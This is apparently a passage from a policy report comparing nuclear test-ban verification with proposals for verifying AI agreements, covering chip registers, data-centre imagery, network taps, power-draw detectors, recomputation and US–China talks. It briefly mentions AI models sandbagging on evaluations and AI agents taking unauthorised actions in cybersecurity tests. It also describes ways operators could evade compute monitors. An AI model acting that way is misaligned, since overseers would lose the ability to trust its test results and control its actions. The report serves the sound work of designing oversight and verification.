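If the tester muffled the explosion, the true yield would be larger than it appeared. Liang cites a 2012 review by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The review also found that a cavity in hard rock might reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

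| Muffling | Yield with the Semipalatinsk formula | Yield with the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity (5–10) | 27–54 tonnes | 180–360 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock (20–40) | 110–220 tonnes | 720–1,400 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt (70) | 380 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |

These figures come from applying the formula to yields far below the range it was made for. Seismologists derived its constants mainly from explosions of kilotons or more, at other sites, using stations around the world. A magnitude measured at one station 720 km away may not be on quite the same scale, and an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8.

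The 1987 chemical explosions in Kazakhstan provide a rare check on the yield estimate at about the right size. Two shots of about 9 tons had magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, whereas the Semipalatinsk formula predicts 2.9. Scaling down from those shots to magnitude 2.75 gives about 3 tonnes, at the low end of NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes, which assumes no muffling. But the 20-ton shot that blew out of the ground reached only 2.7, so the way an explosion acts on the surrounding rock can matter more than the choice of formula.

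The event's military significance depends heavily on whether it was muffled. According to the 2012 review, a country could use explosions below 100 tonnes for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tonnes and a kiloton, it could work on better implosion designs and test compact weapons. A test in that range would be consistent with the signal if China had dug a good cavity. Rodgers and Bermudez think the site is suitable because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock. Nobody has published evidence of a cavity.

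The formula also explains Floyd's first statement. An unmuffled 500-tonne explosion would have a magnitude of about 3.7 with the Nevada constants and 4.2 with the Semipalatinsk ones. The event of 22 June moved the ground roughly 9 to 30 times less than such an explosion would have. Kitov finds that the CTBTO's catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. The CTBTO could rule out a large, unmuffled test, but the United States had not alleged one.

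### An inspection nobody could order

The treaty provides for on-site inspections in this kind of dispute, but only once it enters into force. That requires ratification by all 44 states listed in the treaty, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. By September 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, so these nine states were blocking a treaty that nearly all others had accepted.

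The United States and China are both among the nine countries that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, and said it was not currently pursuing ratification. By not ratifying, both countries have helped make the treaty's strongest means of verification unavailable for checking the US accusation that China broke the test ban.

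With the treaty in force, the United States could first have asked China for an explanation, directly or through the CTBTO. It could then have requested an inspection, which would have required votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Inspectors would have looked for disturbed ground and taken samples of gas and soil. They would have had to arrive within weeks or months to find radioactive xenon, since even the longest-lived of the four isotopes has a half-life of 12 days. The United States made its accusation public more than five years after the event.

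An inspection might still have failed. The treaty's protocol limits the inspected area to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 km in any direction, so one inspection could not have covered both locations Floyd announced. The United States would have needed other intelligence to choose the right place.

The CTBTO has continued to prepare for inspections, although nobody can request one yet. At the end of 2025 it had 140 substitute inspectors on its roster and 96 more in training, and Namibia had agreed to host a full-scale exercise in 2026, the first since 2014. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China, Russia and the United States could get around the legal obstacle by inviting one another to their test sites, which would require only the consent of the three governments.

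### Shared data, separate conclusions

The dispute is good evidence of trust in the data. American officials based their public case on a recording from a station in the shared network. China denied the test without commenting on the recorded events and relied on the CTBTO's first statement as its main proof. Neither government claimed that the recordings were false. In the 1980s Washington kept the constants behind its accusations secret, but in 2026 Norwegian scientists could examine the central evidence and publish an assessment two days after Yeaw described it.

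The analysis showed that a small event occurred at 09:18, probably within about 100 kilometres of the reported locations. It ruled out an unmuffled explosion of hundreds of tonnes, but the event could have been an earthquake, a small chemical explosion or a muffled nuclear test. More analysis of the same weak signal is unlikely to show which it was.

Governments also disagree about what counts as a nuclear test. Liang holds that the negotiators all understood the treaty to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that the treaty doesn't define a nuclear test, and that in practice the line is more political than technical. For the smallest experiments, two governments could have identical measurements and still disagree about whether one of them had broken the ban.

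The data had little visible effect on either government's policy. Trump had announced the resumption of testing more than three months before his officials made the accusation, and China dismissed it before those officials had released the event's magnitude or time. Each government could cite the CTBTO selectively because the system's founders had left the final judgment to states.

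## 2023 to 2026: what AI agreements would need measured, and which measurements have civilian uses

Outsiders can measure far less of a large AI training run than of an underground explosion. To check an agreement on training, governments would have to combine several kinds of measurement, including some they could make only inside the data centre.

Negotiators would first have to decide what to limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, distinguishes limits on the total number of operations from limits on how many operations a set of chips can perform per second. Monitors can check a limit on speed by counting chips. To check a limit on the total, they also need to know what the chips were doing and for how long. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, made companies report training runs above a total of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act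 sets extra rules for models trained with more than 10^25.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so 30,000 chips would finish it in about 96 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw roughly 42 megawatts.

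These figures fit Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. It can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, but large training runs commonly use only 35–45% of a chip's capacity, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results* from CoreWeave, a company that rents out such chips. The chip itself draws up to 700 watts. In its method note *Estimation*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses. This brings the total to about 1.45 kilowatts per H100.

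By late 2026 the same run would need less time or fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most of the largest training runs now seem to use 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips each do the work of about 2.5 H100s (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*), so 12,000 of them could replace the 30,000 H100s. The table below gives each site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work.

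| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for servers, before cooling | Days at 16-bit speed | Days at 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example site | 30,000 | 38 MW | 96 | 48 |
| Huawei's Horinger campus, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | 36 | 18 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The capacity and power figures for the two real sites are estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*. The times assume that a whole site works on one run without losing efficiency. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing, so a monitor who does not know the type of chip can learn little from a power reading.

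The largest sites also shorten the warning time. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 could finish the example run in less than three days, probably before inspectors could arrive.

At the 30,000-chip site, the electricity supplier would notice a new load of 42 megawatts, and satellite images might show the cooling equipment. Neither the load nor the images would reveal whether the chips were doing a training run or other work. The government could also divide the chips among six sites, each drawing about 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might be able to carry out a large training run together.

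### Counting chips

A complete register of AI chips would give an upper limit on what each country could train. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could count the chips in each building and leave cameras to show that none were removed. MIRI, which published their report, says in its *Summary* that states could start this almost immediately with current technology.

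A chip could also report its location by answering coded messages from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, another machine could reply in its place, and current chips are poorly protected against a state that tries this.

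A register would also need a definition of an AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether a state could break an agreement with them. Chips already sold are another problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought 197,789 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted exports in October 2022. It describes the division of worldwide sales by country as imprecise, so the estimate is not accurate to the last few digits.

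Customs records are useful because officials already collect them for taxes and export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The records can also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the gap does not prove smuggling.

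Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The gap between the low and high estimates is about 44 times the size of the example site, which has 30,000 chips. Trade data can therefore show roughly how the two countries compare, but they cannot rule out a secret site of that size.

Customs offices could exchange these records routinely to catch tax fraud, and would find a mismatch like the Malaysian one much sooner. But a government that wanted the smuggled chips would have little reason to take part.

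### Buildings and electricity

Some of the most detailed public monitoring of AI comes from civilians who study photographs of data centres. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They use each cooling unit's type, size and number of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. They then use the total to work out how much power the servers can draw, and estimate the number of chips from that.

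At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Where they could compare their results with another estimate of a site's power, theirs were 77% to 118% of that figure, although they had tuned the method partly on the same data. They expect four in five of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The errors are larger when they mistake one kind of equipment for another. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

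Cottier and Bye's November 2026 estimate for Horinger shows how many assumptions such a figure needs. Satellite photographs showed nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. One zone had so few cooling towers that its buildings probably held no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. Coloured "ghosts" around the fans in some photographs showed that they were turning, and water vapour seemed to be rising from a tower at one building. A reported 76% of the rack space in the whole area was in use. Epoch AI applied this rate to the campus, which gave about 170 megawatts for the three working buildings.

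The photographs showed no chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from what Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Across that range, the example run would take between 21 and 80 days at 16-bit speed. The estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, but not to check a limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents.

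The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's project, argues that images can still show construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, found differences between companies' announcements and the images. At Horinger, the chip types came from sales data, which partly supports the sceptics.

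The database's incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Small sites are easy to miss, and Epoch AI acknowledges that those below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of capacity. The 42-megawatt site in the example is one of these.

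Electricity suppliers could help fill the gap. FAS cites a forecast that data centres will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% now, so grid planners need to know about large new loads with or without AI agreements. A shared register of every load above 20 megawatts would include the example site, but not six sites of 7 megawatts each. It could also miss sites that generate their own power. Colossus 2, for example, has gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

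The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining electricity data with building permits, customs records, public tenders and job advertisements, much as banks combine records to find money laundering. The author calls the idea very raw and took the list of possible data sources from a chatbot. Still, hiding a site from several unrelated offices is harder than hiding it from one.

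### Network traffic

When thousands of chips train a model, they constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a model has a trillion parameters and two sites exchange a two-byte correction for each, they have to send two terabytes every time. A connection of 100 megabits a second would take almost two days to complete one exchange, but it could carry text answers to thousands of users at once.

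Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections themselves. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to everything else. They consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and monitors would not have to see any code. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective. A service that handles video would also need a faster link than one that handles text.

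Another option is to record the data that enters and leaves the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device called a network tap on every cable that leads outside. A single 100-gigabit cable can carry about a petabyte a day, so the tap keeps only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. An auditor can later pick some of the traffic and demand the original data. A closed facility then compares that data with the hash and checks its contents without showing them to the auditor.

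*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya and colleagues, supports taps partly because engineers can add them to existing data centres without replacing the chips. It explains that taps at the edge of a site make it harder to get the results of secret training out, and that taps on the internal network could add protection. Edge taps do not directly prevent the training, and some information could still leave or enter unnoticed inside ordinary messages.

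Cloud companies already measure traffic to bill customers, and their security staff watch for theft. The companies' own records are enough for both purposes, so neither requires a device that a foreign government trusts.

### The current drawn by a chip

Training an AI model and using it to answer questions place different demands on a chip, so the chip draws electric current differently. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours.

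Earlier researchers used labelled examples to teach software to recognise AI training. Kimpson reports that two such systems reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but one of them detected only 43% of training that was disguised in a way its examples had not covered. Kimpson's software instead learned to recognise only permitted activity, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and flagged everything else.

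The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In recordings from a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At a large site with 30,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would give monitors about 3,400 an hour, which is far too many. Monitors could respond only when many chips raised alarms at once, since a large run needs thousands of chips working together, but the experiment used only one chip and could not test this. It also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to adapt a disguise to defeat the software.

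The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the software usually raises constant alarms, which alert the monitor to the problem. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. Monitors can periodically run a known piece of training to check whether the software detects it, much as earthquake stations in the 1960s recorded a test pulse every day. Kimpson found that these tests expose some failures but not all.

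Data-centre engineers already monitor power to manage cooling and find faults, but they have little use for 200,000 readings a second from every chip. For these purposes, data centres would buy a much cruder instrument than the one used in the experiment.

### Logs and recomputation

Cloud companies log which customer used which chips, and for how long, for billing. Monitors could use more detailed logs to account for a site's chip-hours. If permitted jobs take up nearly all of them, too few remain for a large secret run, although the operator could invent log entries.

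Recomputation is a way to check an operator's log of its computing jobs. For each job, the operator records the program, inputs and results, and commits to this record by giving the monitor a hash of it. After receiving the hashes, the monitor chooses a random sample of the work. The operator supplies the full records for the sample, and computers in a closed facility rerun that work. If the results do not match, the log is wrong.

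A monitor can detect false entries in a log by checking a small sample. If 1% of the entries are false and the monitor checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. This holds whether the log has a hundred thousand entries or a hundred million. If only 0.1% of the entries are false, the chance with 300 checks falls to 26%, and the monitor needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

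Honest runs of the same computation can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and the rounding can vary with the order in which they add them. Monitors therefore need to allow small differences. Requiring identical results would slow some jobs, which would give operators a reason to move serious work to chips outside the system.

The closed facility has to handle trade secrets and perhaps military secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes cutting it off from all networks. Fast chips would repeat the work, while much simpler devices would calculate the hashes, compare the results and control what information leaves. Neither government would then have to trust the other's AI chips. Recomputation can only test work that appears in the log, so monitors would still need network taps or power readings to look for unlogged work.

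### Confidential computing and tests of models

Confidential computing, which hides a customer's data while an agreed program processes it, relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip keeps the program and data in a protected part of its memory, calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash with the key. The customer compares this hash with the agreed program's hash and checks the signature with the manufacturer.

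A hospital could use this to confirm that only an approved program had read its patients' records. An arms-control inspector would learn only about the jobs that the operator chose to show, and nothing about other chips in the building. The inspector would also have to trust the manufacturer and rely on the key staying secret, even though a state that owns the chip could attack it for as long as it liked. The Chinese government, for example, would have to trust keys that an American company had installed.

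Scher and Thiergart suggested placing a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists tools that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need, including on-chip metering, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and verification that protects secrets.

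Confidential computing could also make tests of a model more trustworthy. If monitors have the hash of the model in daily use, they can confirm that the operator submitted that same model for testing. Part of the error in the test score is easy to calculate. If a model solves half of 200 tasks, the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about seven percentage points either way.

Larger errors than those from sampling may arise when a model performs worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, or when several models together do what none can do alone. Harack and colleagues list both among the open problems. According to MIRI's summary, as of 2026 the abilities of AI systems are also growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Companies that buy AI products, insurers and regulators all want reliable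 tests for their own reasons, so funding for this work does not depend on a treaty.

### The 2026 pilots

Two companies have begun to combine these pieces on real hardware. One of them, the engineering firm Amodo, is building a trial recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the work as under way and gives no results for the rack. The nearest thing to a published result is Kimpson's experiment, which used a chip that Amodo hosted. Amodo says it was inspired by the Vela programme and the Joint Verification Experiment, neither of which began with a civilian purpose.

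Lucid Computing, a start-up, is installing monitoring equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out plans to test claims about where the chips are, how their owner uses them, and which model they are running. The institute will try to defeat the equipment without showing Lucid its plans in advance. The project is due to last 18 months. The partners have promised to publish the results, including failures, but have not reported any yet.

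One of its targets is to estimate computing from power readings to within 10%. A 10% error is less than two chips in a 16-chip test, but at Colossus 2 it would equal about 111,000 H100s, enough to complete the example run in 26 days. Monitors at a large site would need other evidence to account for that much computing.

Lucid Computing says that its system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a review by Amodo, which found that work on the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security was behind schedule, and that attempts to defeat recomputation had not started. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss these methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), so the field lacks tested systems more than it lacks ideas.

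### What a civilian system could supply

Harack and colleagues think that, without cooperation, states can learn the broad shape of each other's AI infrastructure but cannot reliably learn what the computers are doing. Civilian demand for measurements has roughly the same limit. A grid planner needs to know how many megawatts a site will draw, but not which program will use them. A cloud customer wants proof that one job ran correctly, which would not show a treaty monitor that no forbidden job ran anywhere on the site.

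| Measurement | Ordinary users | What a shared civilian system could supply | What needs access by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks and locations | Customs offices, manufacturers, owners worried about theft | Matched trade records, estimates of national totals | Registers of individual chips, counts inside buildings, remote location checks |
| Construction and power | Grid planners, investors, local residents | Satellite photographs, permits, a register of large electricity loads | Meter readings for each building, entry to confirm the type of chip |
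| Network traffic | Cloud billing and security staff | Totals that operators agree to publish, tests of tap designs | Taps on a site's cables, limits on links between groups of chips |
| Current drawn by chips | Engineers managing cooling and faults | Recordings from volunteer sites, shared methods of analysis | Probes on working chips, honest recordings of permitted work |
| Workload records | Cloud customers, billing staff, auditors | Common log formats, trial recomputation of harmless jobs | Complete logs, random samples, a closed facility to run them again |
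| Model tests | Buyers, insurers, regulators | Shared test methods, results for models on sale | Tests of unreleased models, proof that the tested model is the one in use |

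## 2025 and 2026: jointly run AI systems proposed and begun

By early December 2026 the United States and China had held two confirmed rounds of official AI talks, one in 2024 and one in 2026, and had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They were not jointly measuring anything that an AI agreement would limit. Britain, the United States and several other countries had tested AI models together, but China was not in their network. The more ambitious systems, such as a data centre that two rival governments would oversee together, existed only as designs.

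A civilian system can serve as groundwork for an agreement between rivals only if states run it jointly, a rival takes part, it is useful without a treaty, and it measures something a treaty would limit.

| System | Stage | Run jointly? | Includes a rival? | Useful without a treaty? | Measures what a treaty would limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral data centre | Proposed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
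| Global AI Monitoring Network | Proposed | Yes | If rivals join the treaty | Some of its data | Yes, indirectly |
| US–Chinese research on verification tools | Proposed, apart from joint papers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, but it could supply the instruments |
| Private-data test by a non-profit, a British institute and an AI company | Carried out | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model tests by national AI institutes | Carried out | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the treaty limits what models can do |
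| Public incident databases | Running | Some | As readers only | Yes | No |
| US–China talks and incident channel | Talks held in 2024 and 2026, channel agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these systems meets all four conditions. Those that would include both rivals and measure something relevant do not exist yet.

### A data centre overseen by both sides

Harack expects commercial demand to pay for much of the early work. An AI company could sell more if outsiders could confirm that its products obeyed the law and protected customers' data. Countries that import AI services could demand proof that the provider cannot keep their data. Companies also have reason to want their competitors checked, because a firm that secretly breaks safety rules gains an advantage and a serious accident anywhere could threaten the whole industry.

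Harack proposes a neutral data centre for state secrets, which need stronger protection than today's commercial tools offer. Suppose China wants to check an American training run. The American operator trains on hardware that hashes the programs and data in a way that China can trust. Later the operator takes the original data to a very secure building that both governments oversee. Computers there compare the data with the hashes to confirm that nobody has substituted anything, then run China's tests. China sees the test results but not the American data.

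The centre would also hide China's tests from the American operator. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who knew the questions could train the model to pass. Human inspectors could not replace the equipment because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

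The centre could be fairly small. It would need about 30 chips to repeat a thousandth of the work done at a site with 30,000 chips of the same kind, running for the same time. Choosing its location would be harder, and Harack's article leaves that question open. A host state could cut off the power or tamper with deliveries, so the two governments might insist on putting the centre in a third country or on having one each.

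The commercial argument is weakest for this building. Harack thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, so most customers would have no reason to pay for protection against the United States or China. Some companies with very valuable secrets might want stronger chips, but they would be unlikely to want two governments supervising the premises. Customers may therefore fund the early tools, but the jointly run part would need public money and a political decision.

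### A monitoring network for a treaty

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, assume that a worldwide AI treaty exists and ask how to monitor it. Their proposal came out of a research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. (The centre bears the name of the Swedish delegate who argued in 1962 for monitoring a test ban with civilian earthquake stations.)

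An analysis covered 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and international organisations supplied the inspectors 5% of the time. In multilateral treaties, international organisations supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. These organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

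From this they conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, supported by continuous remote monitoring. The figures only partly support this. International inspectors were involved less than half the time even in multilateral treaties, and counting treaty provisions does not show which ones worked. An agreement that mainly bound the United States and China might well follow the bilateral pattern.

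The proposed Global AI Monitoring Network would combine data on electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use with readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and any site when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic triggers because states have historically not demanded inspections of a violator that a great power protects.

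An automatic trigger would avoid that problem, but every false alarm would send inspectors to an innocent site. Governments might accept this if the visits were brief and routine, but probably not if each one exposed trade secrets or implied guilt. Owners would also be least likely to volunteer readings from sites they wanted to hide.

Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A network that began as a civilian service would also have trouble hiring, but it could train people before a treaty depended on them.

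Grid planners and customs officers already collect some of the data, so governments could pool parts of it now. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not propose this. Their network would belong to an organisation created by a treaty, and they set aside whether states could agree on one.

### Research that rivals could share

Governments may worry that joint research will help a rival more than it helps safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers of joint work: making AI more capable everywhere, helping a rival catch up, revealing other national secrets, and giving a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. It assesses research on verification, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and tests of AI models against these dangers, and judges the first two easier for rivals to work on together.

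Verification research suits cooperation between rivals fairly well because its methods mostly confirm claims that both sides already know. If a developer states how much computing a training run used, a method of confirming the figure is unlikely to help a rival build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Engineers might still learn about weaknesses in the other side's chips, or build in a backdoor that would later let their own government fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

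Protocols, such as safety procedures and standards for reporting incidents, mostly contain knowledge that both sides already have. States sometimes use standards to favour their own companies, but they can agree on them without revealing secrets.

Tests of models are more delicate because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing this can also improve the product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their models' standard settings. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably still be worth sharing, even with an adversary.

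The idea closest to a shared civilian monitoring system is a form of shared infrastructure. Several states would run a computing cluster for safety research and test verification tools on it. Scientists would use the cluster in their everyday work, and the tools would measure how people used its chips, which a treaty might limit. Bucknall and colleagues consider infrastructure harder to share because a partner could misuse the computers or tamper with them, but they also note that a state could more easily detect a rival's dangerous progress on a shared machine.

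Bucknall and colleagues judge the risks of each kind of research but do not try to measure the benefits, so a low-risk project might achieve little. Running a finished tool inside a rival's data centre would also expose far more than developing it on a neutral test bench.

In November 2026 twelve researchers, several of them Chinese, took up the same subject in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They want governments to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, and they discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For example, a company might claim that it ran an agreed safety test before releasing a model. Inspectors could oversee the test, a cryptographic proof could show that the agreed program had run, or equipment in the data centre could record the run.

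Their advice on joint research is cautious. They want both sides to be able to trust the research, and they expect practical arrangements to need more testing and discussions with public authorities and industry. Bucknall and colleagues favor working together early because each side will trust a tool more if it helped to build it. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, so the two are not independent. But the later paper also has Chinese co-authors, which shows that interest in verification is not confined to the West.

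Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar case without relying on American colleagues. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating: "The logic is sound, but the order is wrong." Dong cites Cold War seismic monitoring and wants Chinese, American and other scientists to decide together which abilities to test and how to check models without exposing trade secrets. AI systems could also keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

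Dong objects mainly to who sets the standards. American institutions write most of the criteria for judging the risks of American companies' models, and Dong argues that the language of safety has also helped Washington justify export controls and shut out competitors. A system that the United States designed and then invited China to join would face this objection, and China might stay out, as the Soviet Union stayed out of the American earthquake network of the 1960s.

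### What Western institutions have already tried

The joint technical work carried out so far has involved friendly institutions. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, and the American AI company Anthropic. According to Harack, they showed how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, while each kept its data from the others.

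Harack thinks developers and government institutes could use this approach on a large scale today. It would suit tests in which a company wants to protect its model and the testers want to protect their questions. But the demonstration did not measure how much computing anyone used, and no hostile state tried to break it. The demonstration supports the capacity claim for ordinary commercial secrets, but does not show whether the method would work between rivals.

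National AI institutes have also tested models together. The British and American institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. In November 2024, an international network of these institutes began work with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In a pilot exercise, the network tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on its general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in different languages. The institutes found that small differences in testing method could change the results.

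That finding would matter to a treaty limiting what models may do, because two governments that test the same model in slightly different ways may disagree about whether it is within the limit. The institutes discovered the problem on a public model, when no accusation depended on the score. Advocates of early joint work hope for this sort of practice.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the network's joint exercise used testing software that two members had developed separately, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The Institute for Progress wants countries with AI institutes to build technical capacity for verification together, which would extend their work beyond the behaviour of models to computing and data centres.

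Shared incident databases already have many users. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an AI Incidents Monitor, and a separate AI Incident Database is open to anyone. Both rely on news articles, so they contain only what somebody has made public. For example, neither could have included the 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during the British institute's cybersecurity tests until the institute reported them on 4 August 2026.

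Bucknall and colleagues recommend rules on what to report to whom, and a common definition of an AI incident so that countries' records become comparable. They argue that good estimates of risk may also need data on incidents that never reach the press. China and the United States could agree on a common definition without sharing any data at first. However, even a complete incident database would not show how many chips a country was using or what it was training.

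### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and then the talks lapsed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to staffing. The officials in charge were diplomats and White House staff who had no institution behind them with both technical knowledge and authority, and their channel ended when the administration changed.

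Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within four to eight weeks. They came about four months after the agreement, in September, when the two sides discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

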